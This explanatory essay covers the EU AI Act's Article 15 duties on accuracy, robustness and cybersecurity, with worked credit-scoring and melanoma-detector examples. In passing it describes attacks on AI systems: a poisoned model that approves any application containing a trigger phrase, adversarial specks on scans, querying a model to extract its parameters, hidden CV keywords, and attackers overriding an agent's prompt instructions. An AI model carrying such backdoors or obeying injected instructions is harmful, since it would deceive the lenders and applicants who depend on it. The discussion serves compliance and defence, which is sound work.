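# Accuracy and secure inference for trained models under EU law

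## AI systems, trained models and the EU rules that apply to them

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for a larger group that it classes as high-risk, and places light duties or none on the rest. Article 15 requires companies to make high-risk systems accurate, robust and secure against attack. Whether they can depends largely on the trained model, the component that turns an input such as a loan application into an output such as a credit score.

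### Models, training and inference

A model is a mathematical function that contains adjustable numbers, its parameters. Take a made-up model that estimates the chance that a borrower will default. It has two inputs: *d*, the share of the borrower's income that goes on existing debts, and *m*, the number of payments the borrower missed in the past year. The model first computes a score,

*z* = −3 + 4*d* + 0.8*m*,

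and then squeezes that score into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A borrower who spends half of their income on debts and missed one payment gets *z* = −0.2, which makes *p* about 0.45. For a borrower who spends a quarter and missed nothing, *p* is about 0.12.

A training program found the numbers −3, 4 and 0.8. It started from arbitrary values, predicted the outcome for thousands of past loans, compared the predictions with what those borrowers did, and adjusted each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeated this until the error stopped falling. The past loans match the legal definition of training data, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* reproduces as data for training a system "through fitting its learnable parameters". Inference comes after training, when the lender freezes the parameters and runs the formula on a new applicant.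 Training a large model can take weeks and happens now and then, while inference often takes a fraction of a second and happens every time somebody uses the system.

Real models range from a handful of parameters to many billions, and the large ones are usually neural networks, which are long chains of simple functions that feed into one another. Size matters for the law because it makes a model's behaviour harder to work out from its parameters. Anyone can see from the small formula above that missed payments raise the estimated risk, but reading a billion parameters that way is impractical. Developers therefore learn how a large model behaves mostly by testing it, and a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

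### What surrounds the model

No lender sells or uses a bare formula. A finished AI system looks more like this:

**input → pre-processing → model → post-processing → human**

In the credit example, the input is an application form and a bank statement. Pre-processing code extracts the two figures and puts them in the format the model expects. The model returns 0.45. Post-processing code compares that with a cut-off, say 0.40, and displays "refuse". A loan officer then reads the screen and decides, or accepts the result without reviewing it.

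Errors can enter at any of these points, even when the model works correctly. If the pre-processing code passes the debt share as 50 instead of 0.5, the model computes a default probability of almost 100% for a borrower whose correct result is 45%. If the lender moves the cut-off from 0.40 to 0.50, a borrower with a 45% default probability gets the loan instead of being refused. The AI Act applies the accuracy and security duties to the whole system, of which the model is one part. A provider with a bad model probably could not comply, but a provider with an excellent model can still breach the law if another part of the system fails. General-purpose models, such as large language models, have a separate chapter in the Act.

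### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex I, a list of EU product laws on goods such as lifts, toys and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the system must meet two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of those laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must be of a kind that needs a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an independent body.

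The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives an AI application in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a safety component. Another example is AI that controls when a lift's doors close and detects obstacles. The provider may only want the lift to run efficiently, but the Commission counts the AI as a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone. An AI system that recommends music inside a connected toy is not a safety component, since neither its purpose nor its failure affects safety.

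The second route is Annex III, which lists sensitive uses of AI in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. It covers software that sorts CVs for recruiters. It also covers credit scoring, so even a model as small as the one above could fall under Article 15. A system is exempt from Annex III if it poses no significant risk of harm and does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for an assessment that a person will make. The provider has to document that judgement and register the system, and systems that profile people are never exempt.

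Whether an AI system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* describes as the use that the provider specifies in the information it supplies. The same text classifier is high-risk if a company sells it for ranking job applicants but not if the company sells it for sorting a newspaper's letters. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on borderline cases by 2 February 2026. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) came out for comment in May.

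### Providers, deployers and fines

The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority in a professional activity. A software firm that sells a credit-scoring system is a provider, and the bank that buys and uses it is a deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own system is both. Article 15 applies to the provider. Deployers have lighter duties, mainly to follow the instructions for use, keep a competent person in charge and monitor how the system performs.

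A provider that breaches the high-risk requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, the maximum that Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists for most operator obligations. For large companies the higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. Since the 2026 amendment, the lower figure has also applied to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category.

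### How EU product law works

The AI Act follows the method of older EU laws on the safety of goods. Legislators write only broad essential requirements into the law. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but contains no percentages. The detail goes into harmonised standards, which are technical documents that the Commission requests from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Experts at these bodies, many of them from industry, draft the standards.

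These standards are voluntary, but providers have a strong reason to follow them. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider who doesn't follow the standard has to make the whole case for compliance itself. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has been published and the others are still in development.

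Before selling the system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment. Depending on the product, either the provider checks its own work and signs a declaration, or a notified body, a testing organisation designated by a national authority, examines the system. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies. Nobody outside the company needs to look at the accuracy figures for a CV sorter or a credit scorer before it goes on sale, though market surveillance authorities can investigate afterwards. These assessments therefore depend heavily on how honestly and competently providers test their own models.

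Annex I products follow the assessment procedure in their own product law, with the AI requirements added. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards for all the relevant requirements. Under the AI Act, the manufacturer can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If either accuracy or cybersecurity has no harmonised standard or substitute specification when the rules start to apply, manufacturers cannot use the option.

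### What changed in 2026

Late standards are also the main reason why the high-risk rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The regulation moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to **2 December 2027**, and for Annex I systems from 2 August 2027 to **2 August 2028**. Its recitals attribute the postponement to the delay in the standards and the slow set-up of national authorities.

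Systems already on the market by those dates get a grace period. The Act applies to them only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and new units of an unchanged type also count as already on the market. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. The recital on the grace period does not mention retraining. This omission matters because a model with new parameters can behave quite differently even if its documented design stays the same.

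The amendment does not change the wording of Article 15. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. On Article 15, that is about right for Annex III systems, because the duty is the same but applies sixteen months later. But it understates the changes for physical products, because several new provisions affect how, or whether, Article 15 applies to them.

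The amendment's largest change was to move machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The AI Act's requirements apply directly only to products in Section A. A camera system that stops a factory robot when a person walks into its cell can still count as high-risk, but Article 15 no longer binds its provider directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the standards for the AI Act.

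Medical devices remain in Section A. The European Parliament and Council name the two medical device regulations as examples of Section A law, so the maker of a diagnostic model must comply with both Article 15 and device law. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt rules specifying where Articles 9 to 15 can be relaxed for Section A products because their own legislation already protects people equally well. It is not yet clear whether those rules will relax the accuracy or cybersecurity duties for medical devices.

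A last addition, Article 42(3), repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. Under certain conditions, compliance with that law counts as compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

### Two meanings of "secure inference"

The phrase "secure inference" has two quite different meanings. The broad one is protecting the whole prediction process, both from people who try to manipulate the outputs and from leaks of the inputs, training data or parameters. This is the sense that fits Article 15, which, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists both doctored inputs and "confidentiality attacks" among the threats that providers must address where appropriate.

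Cryptographers usually use "secure inference" more narrowly, to mean running a model on data that the party running it cannot read. "Encrypted inference" is a clearer name for this. One method is secret sharing. Suppose the borrower's debt share is 0.5. The borrower's computer splits it into two random-looking numbers that add up to 0.5, say 7.3 and −6.8, and sends one to each of two servers that do not collude. Each server multiplies its number by the model's parameter, 4, giving 29.2 and −27.2. The results add up to 2, which is 4 × 0.5, and neither server has seen the 0.5. (Real schemes draw the shares from a fixed range of whole numbers, so that one share alone reveals nothing.) Additions and multiplications by known parameters are easy to do this way. Turning *z* into a probability is harder because the servers have to exchange messages, which takes time. The other main method, homomorphic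 encryption, needs only one server, which calculates directly on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the borrower can decrypt.

Encrypted inference hides the input from whoever operates the servers. This is especially important when a hospital or bank rents servers from someone else, and it matters for data protection law as well as the AI Act. Encryption does not protect against false inputs. The servers will still compute a wrong answer from them, and the operator is less likely to notice because they cannot see the data. Encryption also does not stop a customer from working out the model's parameters. A customer who may query the small credit model freely needs only three queries. They can calculate the −3 from the probability returned when both inputs are zero, then the 4 from a query with only *d* set to 1, and the 0.8 from a query with only *m* set to 1.

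## Article 15 of the AI Act: what it asks of the model and of the whole system

Article 15 has five short paragraphs, which Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces as they have stood since July 2026. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into individual requirements and counts eight in Article 15, of which six concern risks specific to AI, one concerns process and one concerns documentation.

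### The five paragraphs

Article 15(1) requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that they reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in all three respects throughout their lifecycle. The duty concerns design, but the results appear at inference, each time a system scores an applicant or ranks a CV. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), high-risk systems are the only category with a direct legal duty to be accurate. Accuracy here means more than the share of correct predictions. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) equates it with performance, a system's ability "to achieve its intended purpose". If 5% of borrowers default, a credit model that predicts repayment for everybody is right 95% of the time but fails to identify any of the borrowers who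 will default.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission, not providers, to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) take this as an acknowledgement that such methods are still lacking. The paragraph does not mention cybersecurity, though "any other relevant performance metrics" might include it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 15 into a questionnaire for developers of hiring tools, and includes a question on whether the developer has looked for EU-approved benchmarks. Looking for them is sensible preparation, but a provider who does not do so does not breach paragraph 2.

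Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Article 13 adds the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, and any known circumstances that could lower them. If tests showed that a credit model was less accurate for self-employed applicants, the provider would have to tell the bank. The bank can then compare the declared figures with the model's performance in daily use.

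Under the robustness duty in paragraph 4, systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or around it. If pre-processing code turns a debt share of 0.5 into 50, for example, a robust system would have a plausibility check that holds the application back. The paragraph mentions backups and fail-safe plans as options, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text on robustness, adds mechanisms that interrupt the system safely. A backup copy of the same model keeps the service running when a server fails, but it makes the same mistake as the original on an unusual input. Systems that keep learning after release must also have safeguards against feedback loops, in which a model's outputs distort the data it later learns from.

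Under paragraph 5, a system must be resilient when "unauthorised third parties" exploit its vulnerabilities to put it to a different use, change its outputs or affect how well it works. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control listed threats that exploit AI-specific vulnerabilities. Of these threats, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks happen at inference. Poisoning happens earlier, when someone tampers with the training data or a pre-trained component, but the damage also appears at inference. For example, a poisoned credit model might work normally except that it approves any application containing a particular phrase.

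The phrase "unauthorised third parties" does not clearly cover some attackers. A loan applicant who doctors a bank statement is allowed to submit documents, so the phrase covers the applicant only if "unauthorised" refers to the tampering. A bank employee who abuses full access rights to the system is harder to include, since the employee is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party.

### Does the duty apply to the model or to the system?

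Article 15 nearly always applies its accuracy and resilience requirements to the "high-risk AI system" as a whole. Only the last sentence of paragraph 5 separately addresses the training data, the pre-trained components, the inputs and the model. Most research on robustness tests models by themselves, so a provider who has such test results needs to know what they prove about the finished product.

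Nolte, Rateike and Finck conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the provider must assess each component and then combine the results. Two years earlier, the European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, had taken the opposite approach in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the draft law. It applied the security requirement to the system as a whole, so the provider first assesses the risks of the complete system and then decides where to place the defences. A weak model can be acceptable if other measures make up for it.

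Suppose a lender's system uses a model to read scanned bank statements and work out each applicant's debt share. Fraudsters add specks to their scans that are too faint for a clerk to notice but make the model read lower debts. In tests, this tricks the model alone in 90 of 100 attempts. The provider then adds a filter that stops 98 of 100 doctored scans before they reach the model.

A provider who follows Nolte and colleagues would record a 90% failure rate for the model and a 2% failure rate for the filter, then multiply them to find that 1.8% of attempts succeed (0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018). A provider who follows the Joint Research Centre would attack the complete system, find about the same rate, and consider whether the resulting harm is acceptable.

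Multiplying the two rates no longer gives the attack's true success rate once the fraudsters adapt, because it assumes that doctored scans that pass the filter are no better than others at fooling the model. Fraudsters who know about the filter will design specks that defeat both the filter and the model. If 30% of these new scans pass the filter and 90% of those fool the model, the success rate is 27%. A determined attack on the complete system would have revealed this, but separate tests of the model and the filter with the old scans would not have.

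Testing only the complete system can also hide weaknesses in the model. Suppose the bank later lets mortgage brokers upload scans through a channel that bypasses the filter. The success rate jumps to 90%, and a provider who never tested the model alone would have no reason to expect it. A security test also does not measure the delays the filter causes. If the filter wrongly stops 3% of genuine scans, 300 of every 10,000 honest applicants have to wait for a manual check. The filter also does nothing against someone who sends ordinary scans to learn the model's parameters.

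The Joint Research Centre's reading of the law is the better one. The duty of resilience applies to the system, and the technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which include whatever stands between an attacker and the model. Paragraph 5 also supports this reading because it covers responding to attacks and resolving them, which a model cannot do, so those tasks fall to logs, alarms and people. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) interprets resilience in Article 15 as the ability to fail gracefully and in a controlled way. If that is correct, a provider does not breach the duty merely because somebody fools the model once.

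Nolte and colleagues are more convincing on the evidence that a provider needs. Without separate results for the model, the provider cannot tell how much the system depends on the filter, or what a later change to the filter would do. A careful provider would therefore test the components separately and also attack the whole system. Article 15 does not require the model to pass alone, but the European Commission's researchers accept that other measures will not always make up for the model's weaknesses. They also accept that some systems built on emerging AI techniques may be unable to comply unless their designers add new controls of proven effectiveness.

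Some of the best compensating measures don't depend on recognising an attack. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) discusses agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. If an agent should only read records, its connection to the database should not allow changes. An instruction in the agent's prompt is not enough, because an attacker may be able to override it. A read-only connection still prevents changes even if the attacker fully controls the model's output. It restricts only the agent's actions, though, so the agent can still give an applicant the wrong score.

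### How much resilience is enough

Article 15 uses different wording for each of the three properties:

| Property | Level required | Measures mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "appropriate" | declaration in the instructions for use |
| Robustness | "appropriate", and "as resilient as possible" | technical and organisational |
| Cybersecurity | "appropriate", and "resilient" | technical, in proportion to circumstances and risks |

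Nolte and colleagues infer from this wording that robustness is the stricter duty. "Appropriate" allows a provider to weigh the benefit of a measure against its cost and stop when the remaining risk is modest. Under "as resilient as possible", the provider should add any further safeguard that would help. This ranking is odd because attackers, unlike accidents, look for weak spots, so one would expect the law to be at least as strict about attacks.

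Read literally, the robustness duty would also undermine the accuracy duty. A credit model that returns 0.20 for every applicant is unaffected by errors in its inputs, but it is useless. Less extreme designs involve the same trade-off. If software misreads the first borrower's debt share as 0.6 instead of 0.5, the credit model's default probability rises from 0.45 to 0.55. Halving the parameter for debt from 4 to 2 would halve the effect on the score *z* of both the misreading and any real difference in debt. Tamponi and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in neural networks, where batch normalisation, a common training technique, makes models more accurate but leaves some of them easier to attack.

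Articles 8 and 9 set the limit that paragraph 4 lacks. Under Article 8, providers must comply with all the high-risk requirements, taking into account the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A defence found only in very recent research papers is unlikely to be generally acknowledged, so "possible" in paragraph 4 presumably means possible with established methods. Article 9 requires the provider to balance the requirements against one another and to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". It also requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has set beforehand.

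The same articles also make the security duty stricter than paragraph 5 alone suggests. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks by design "in as far as technically feasible", and it does not distinguish between accidents and attacks. A provider can hardly leave out a feasible defence against doctored scans just because paragraph 5 lacks the words "as possible".

The two duties are therefore much closer than their wording suggests, but they still differ. Article 9 covers only those risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that design, development or better information can reasonably reduce. If a software fault makes the bank lend to people who cannot repay, and the only serious loss is the bank's own, Article 9 hardly applies, so how far the provider must go depends on the wording of Article 15. Its phrase "as resilient as possible" gives an authority a firmer basis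 for objecting to a missing safeguard than "resilient" alone would.

### Accidents and attacks

Article 15 treats unintended problems as a matter of robustness (paragraph 4) and deliberate interference by third parties as a matter of cybersecurity (paragraph 5). The AI Act does not define cybersecurity, and the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines it more broadly. That definition is based on protection from "cyber threats", which the version on EUR-Lex defines as "any potential circumstance, event or action" that could harm network and information systems, their users or other people. This includes a flooded server room or a faulty update as well as a break-in. The broad definition suits a law about keeping networks safe and running, because a hospital whose computers are down has the same problem whatever the cause.

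If Article 15 used the 2019 definition of cybersecurity, the term would cover most of robustness and paragraph 4 would add little. Nolte and colleagues instead distinguish cybersecurity from robustness by intent. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 76*, supports this distinction by describing cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties". The 2019 definition may not last, since the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) would repeal the law that contains it.

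Machine-learning researchers use the word "robustness" for what Article 15 treats as two duties, robustness and cybersecurity. Tamponi and colleagues set out the usual division. Natural (or non-adversarial) robustness is stable performance under disturbances that arise by themselves, such as noise or distribution shift. Adversarial robustness is stable performance on inputs that somebody has altered to mislead the model. Natural robustness falls under paragraph 4 and adversarial robustness under paragraph 5. A research paper that reports a "robust" image classifier may therefore offer evidence only for the cybersecurity duty.

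The two also need different measurements. Non-adversarial tests estimate how often typical disturbances cause errors, while adversarial tests look for the worst result an attacker can achieve within some limit. In the earlier example, the lender refuses the borrower with a debt share of 0.5 because the default probability of 0.45 is above the cut-off of 0.40. If the scanning software misreads debt shares by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely, the model wrongly approves this borrower about one time in four, when the reading is too low by more than about 0.05. A fraudster who can shift the figure by the same 0.1 will always shift it downwards, which lowers the default probability to 0.35 and gets the loan approved every time.

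Even then, "robust" means little until the provider specifies which aspect of performance must hold up and under which disturbances, which Tamponi and colleagues call "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". A video filter for children should above all keep harmful clips out when conditions change, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A shoplifting detector may need to keep catching thieves even if it raises false alarms. The relevant disturbances also vary. Resistance to deliberate attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

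Tamponi and colleagues point out that a robustness test compares performance under disturbance with performance under normal conditions, so somebody has to measure the normal performance first. For an agent, that means measuring how well it ordinarily does its job. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) considers robustness the most useful part of Article 15 for agents because, unlike accuracy, it "does not presuppose a fixed standard", but the need for this measurement makes that only partly right.

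The legal division is hardest to apply when the cause is unknown. Specks on a scan may come from a fraudster or from dust on the glass, and the file looks the same either way. One filter may handle both, but whether the specks count as an attack or an accident still affects what the provider has to prove. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 77* keeps the robustness and accuracy requirements in place when a provider relies on the Cyber Resilience Act for security, so the provider must still show that the model is robust to dust.

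### Words the Act leaves undefined

Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 15 leaves several terms undefined, including "consistently". This could mean stability over time. For example, two credit models may both be 90% accurate over a year, but one stays close to 90% every month while the other swings between 98% and 82%. The word could also mean equal performance across places or groups of people, or that the same person should get the same answer after the provider retrains the model. Retraining can change individual results even when overall accuracy stays the same, a problem researchers call predictive multiplicity. Since systems must perform consistently "in those respects", meaning accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, stable levels over time seem the most natural reading. Identical answers for each individual are the hardest to derive from the text.

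The main uncertainty about "lifecycle" is when it ends. Article 15 uses this word, while Article 12 requires logs over the system's "lifetime" and Article 13 requires the provider to state an expected lifetime. The Act does not explain whether the two words mean the same thing. If they do, a provider might shorten the duty by declaring a lifetime of three years, even though banks may use the system for ten. If "lifecycle" runs until the last bank switches the system off, the provider could owe security updates for a product it stopped selling long ago. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* does not define the term, but asks developers whether the design allows anyone to check that accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are being maintained.

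The list in paragraph 5 ends with "model flaws", which is out of place because a flaw is not an attack, unlike the earlier items: poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* records the item as the "exploitation of model flaws", which implies an attacker. This narrower reading fits better, because paragraph 5 opens with third parties who exploit vulnerabilities. If the term covered any defect in the model, ordinary mistakes, which every trained model makes, would count as cybersecurity problems, and the division between paragraphs 4 and 5 would disappear.

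The Commission may provide official answers in the guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 that it must issue under *Article 96* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only classification.

### AI-specific vulnerabilities and the missing organisational measures

The list of threats in paragraph 5 applies only to "AI specific vulnerabilities", another undefined term. Nolte and colleagues propose treating a vulnerability as AI-specific if it would disappear when the model was replaced with a component that is not AI. Specks on a scan meet this test, since they would have no effect if the bank received the figures as digital data and ordinary code added them up. A weak password on the results database does not, because it stays weak whatever produces the results. The provider must still fix the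 password, as the general duty in paragraph 5 covers all system vulnerabilities. However, the detailed list does not apply to it, and according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* the draft European cybersecurity standard covers only the AI-specific part.

The test works less well for confidentiality attacks. The three queries that reveal the small credit model's parameters would work just as well if a banker had written those numbers by hand. By the replacement test this weakness is therefore not AI-specific, although paragraph 5 lists confidentiality attacks among the AI-specific threats. Leaks of training data do count as AI-specific under the test, because a handwritten formula has no training data. The result also depends on what replaces the model. A job applicant who hides keywords in white text may fool a language model that ranks CVs, and would also fool a simple keyword counter, but not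 a recruiter reading a printout.

Mishcon de Reya's copy of the recital suggests classifying attacks by their target instead. It separates attacks that use AI-specific assets, such as training data and trained models, from attacks on other digital assets or the underlying infrastructure. Stealing the credit model's parameters is then AI-specific because the trained model is the target. A provider would be unwise to rely on the replacement test to exclude threats that paragraph 5 names. The test is more useful for weaknesses that the paragraph does not list.

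Nolte and colleagues also identify another gap in paragraph 5, which refers only to technical solutions, whereas paragraph 4 requires "technical and organisational measures" for robustness. Much of security is organisational, including training staff and deciding who may replace the model file. Someone must also be responsible for reading alerts, or a filter that detects 500 manipulated scans overnight will achieve less. It is hard to see how a provider could "respond to" and "resolve" attacks with software alone, so the technical duty seems to imply some organisational measures.

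Other laws fill part of the gap. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* considers most elements of Article 15's security duty already covered by other EU cybersecurity rules. The recruitment questionnaire includes a question on one of these, NIS2, the EU directive on cyber risk management in important sectors. But NIS2 does not apply to every company that makes a high-risk system. For a small developer of CV-sorting software outside its scope, the clearest organisational duties in the AI Act are the general ones on risk management and quality management, and neither specifies who should be allowed to replace the model.

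## A skin-cancer detector: deciding whether a model is accurate enough

Because Article 15 sets no figure for accuracy, every provider has to decide what to measure and what result is good enough. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide that decision into four choices: which metrics to use, how to weigh them against each other, how to measure them, and where to set the threshold for release. Their example is a model that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. They argue that each choice looks technical but involves a judgement about which mistakes matter most.

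A melanoma detector would probably count as high-risk. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, only the narrow group of medical devices that manufacturers may certify themselves can fall outside the category. A separate reform of device law could change how Article 15 applies to these products. *A single regulatory framework for AI-enabled medical devices* describes a December 2025 Commission proposal to move the device regulations to Section B of Annex I. The European Parliament's health committee has kept most of that proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

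### Which metrics to use

Suppose a provider tests a detector on 100,000 moles from the general population, of which 200 are melanomas. A true positive (TP) is a melanoma the detector flags, and a false negative (FN) is a melanoma it misses. A true negative (TN) is a benign mole it clears, and a false positive (FP) is a benign mole it flags.

A program that labels every mole "benign" without analysing the picture is right about 99,800 of 100,000 moles. Its statistical accuracy is 99.8%, even though it detects no cancers.

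A working model returns a probability for each mole, and the provider picks a cut-off above which the system recommends a referral. Suppose the model finds 190 of the melanomas with a low cut-off but also flags 19,960 benign moles. With a high cut-off, it finds 170 melanomas and flags 4,990 benign moles.

| Metric | Formula | Always "benign" | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | (TP + TN) / all moles | 99.8% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
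| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 95% | 85% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 100% | 80% | 95% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 50% | 87.5% | 90% |
| F1-score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.019 | 0.063 |

The useless program, which always answers "benign", ranks first by statistical accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues chose 99.8% because a real app advertises it. The news headline they cite describes the app's accuracy "in ruling out cancer". That wording suggests another metric, the negative predictive value, which is the share of "benign" results that are correct, or TN / (TN + FN). The useless program also scores 99.8% on that metric.

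Precision is low at both cut-offs because melanoma is so rare. With the low cut-off, the system flags 20,150 moles and only 190 of them are cancers. Precision depends on π, the share of melanomas among the moles tested:

precision = sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

In a clinic where 40% of the lesions are melanomas, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 76% instead of 0.9%. A provider who tests in such a clinic and sells to family doctors must therefore recalculate precision before declaring it.

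The F1-score in the table is one version of the F-score, which combines precision and recall:

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

A larger β gives recall more weight. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen melanoma higher than a randomly chosen benign mole, with ties counting as half. It covers all possible cut-offs, so the low and high settings in the table have the same AUROC, and the program that always answers "benign" gets 0.5.

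A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when the disease is rare. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.92 across studies of dermatology models. If a detector achieved that on the 100,000 moles, a melanoma would, on average, rank below about 8,000 benign moles (8% of 99,800).

The provider chooses the metrics but must declare them under Article 15(3). It must also explain in the technical documentation why they suit the specific system, as the European Commission's *Annex IV* page shows. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *What Article 15 actually asks for* suggests a useful order for this explanation, which starts with the intended purpose and moves to the foreseeable harm, the type of error that causes it, and finally the metric. For a detector that helps family doctors decide on referrals, the worst harm is an untreated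 melanoma. False negatives cause it, and sensitivity measures how often they occur. Another harm is unnecessary biopsies, which false positives cause, so the provider would also report specificity. Neither harm leads to statistical accuracy as the metric.

### How many false alarms is one missed melanoma worth?

The low cut-off finds more cancers and the high one raises fewer false alarms, so the provider has to weigh the two kinds of error. Let *U* be the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one missed melanoma. The total harm, counted in false alarms, is then *U* × FN + FP. This is 200*U* for the program that always answers "benign", 10*U* + 19,960 for the low cut-off and 30*U* + 4,990 for the high one. The program that always answers "benign" does the least harm if *U* is below about 29, the high cut-off if *U* is between about 29 and 750, and the low cut-off if *U* is above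 about 750.

Statistical accuracy implies that *U* is 1, which hardly anyone would defend for cancer. Balanced accuracy makes the value of a missed cancer depend on the mix of lesions in the test set, because it gives melanomas as a group the same weight as benign moles as a group. There are 499 benign moles here for every melanoma, so it sets *U* at 499. On a test set in which one lesion in five is a melanoma, it would set *U* at 4.

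The F-score has a setting for this purpose, β, but its effect is hard to predict. In this example, the high cut-off scores higher on both F1 and F10, and the low cut-off scores higher only when β passes about 25. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that someone who sees only the final score would have to work hard to recover the judgement behind it.

They also object on ethical grounds to *U* itself, because it assumes that a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of a health service. The objection is fair, but a provider makes that trade even without naming a number. A provider who chooses the low cut-off over the high one accepts 14,970 more false alarms to find 20 more melanomas, and so acts as if *U* were at least 750.

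Developers of real products have balanced sensitivity and specificity differently. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* compares skin-lesion algorithms, including one that favours sensitivity at the expense of specificity and another that does the reverse.

Annex IV requires the provider to document what the system is designed to optimise for and any trade-offs in the technical solutions chosen to meet the Act's requirements. A single combined score would make that record much less useful. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour reporting each metric separately, although the annex explicitly requires separate figures only for groups of people. Separate reporting adds no burden for the melanoma detector's provider, which has only two figures to report.

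### How to measure them

The model found 190 of 200 melanomas, but on another 200 it would probably do slightly better or worse. A confidence interval shows how far the measured rate could plausibly be from the true one. The Wilson interval, a common choice for proportions, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of melanomas and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 190 out of 200, it runs from about 91% to 97%.

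Suppose that 20 of the 200 melanomas came from patients with dark skin, and that the model found 19 of them. The rate is again 95%, but the interval runs from about 76% to 99%, so the model may miss anywhere from one melanoma in a hundred to nearly one in four in this group. The intervals are even wider for smaller groups. If the model found all 10 melanomas in dark-skinned women and 9 of 10 in dark-skinned men, the intervals would be 72% to 100% and 60% to 98%.

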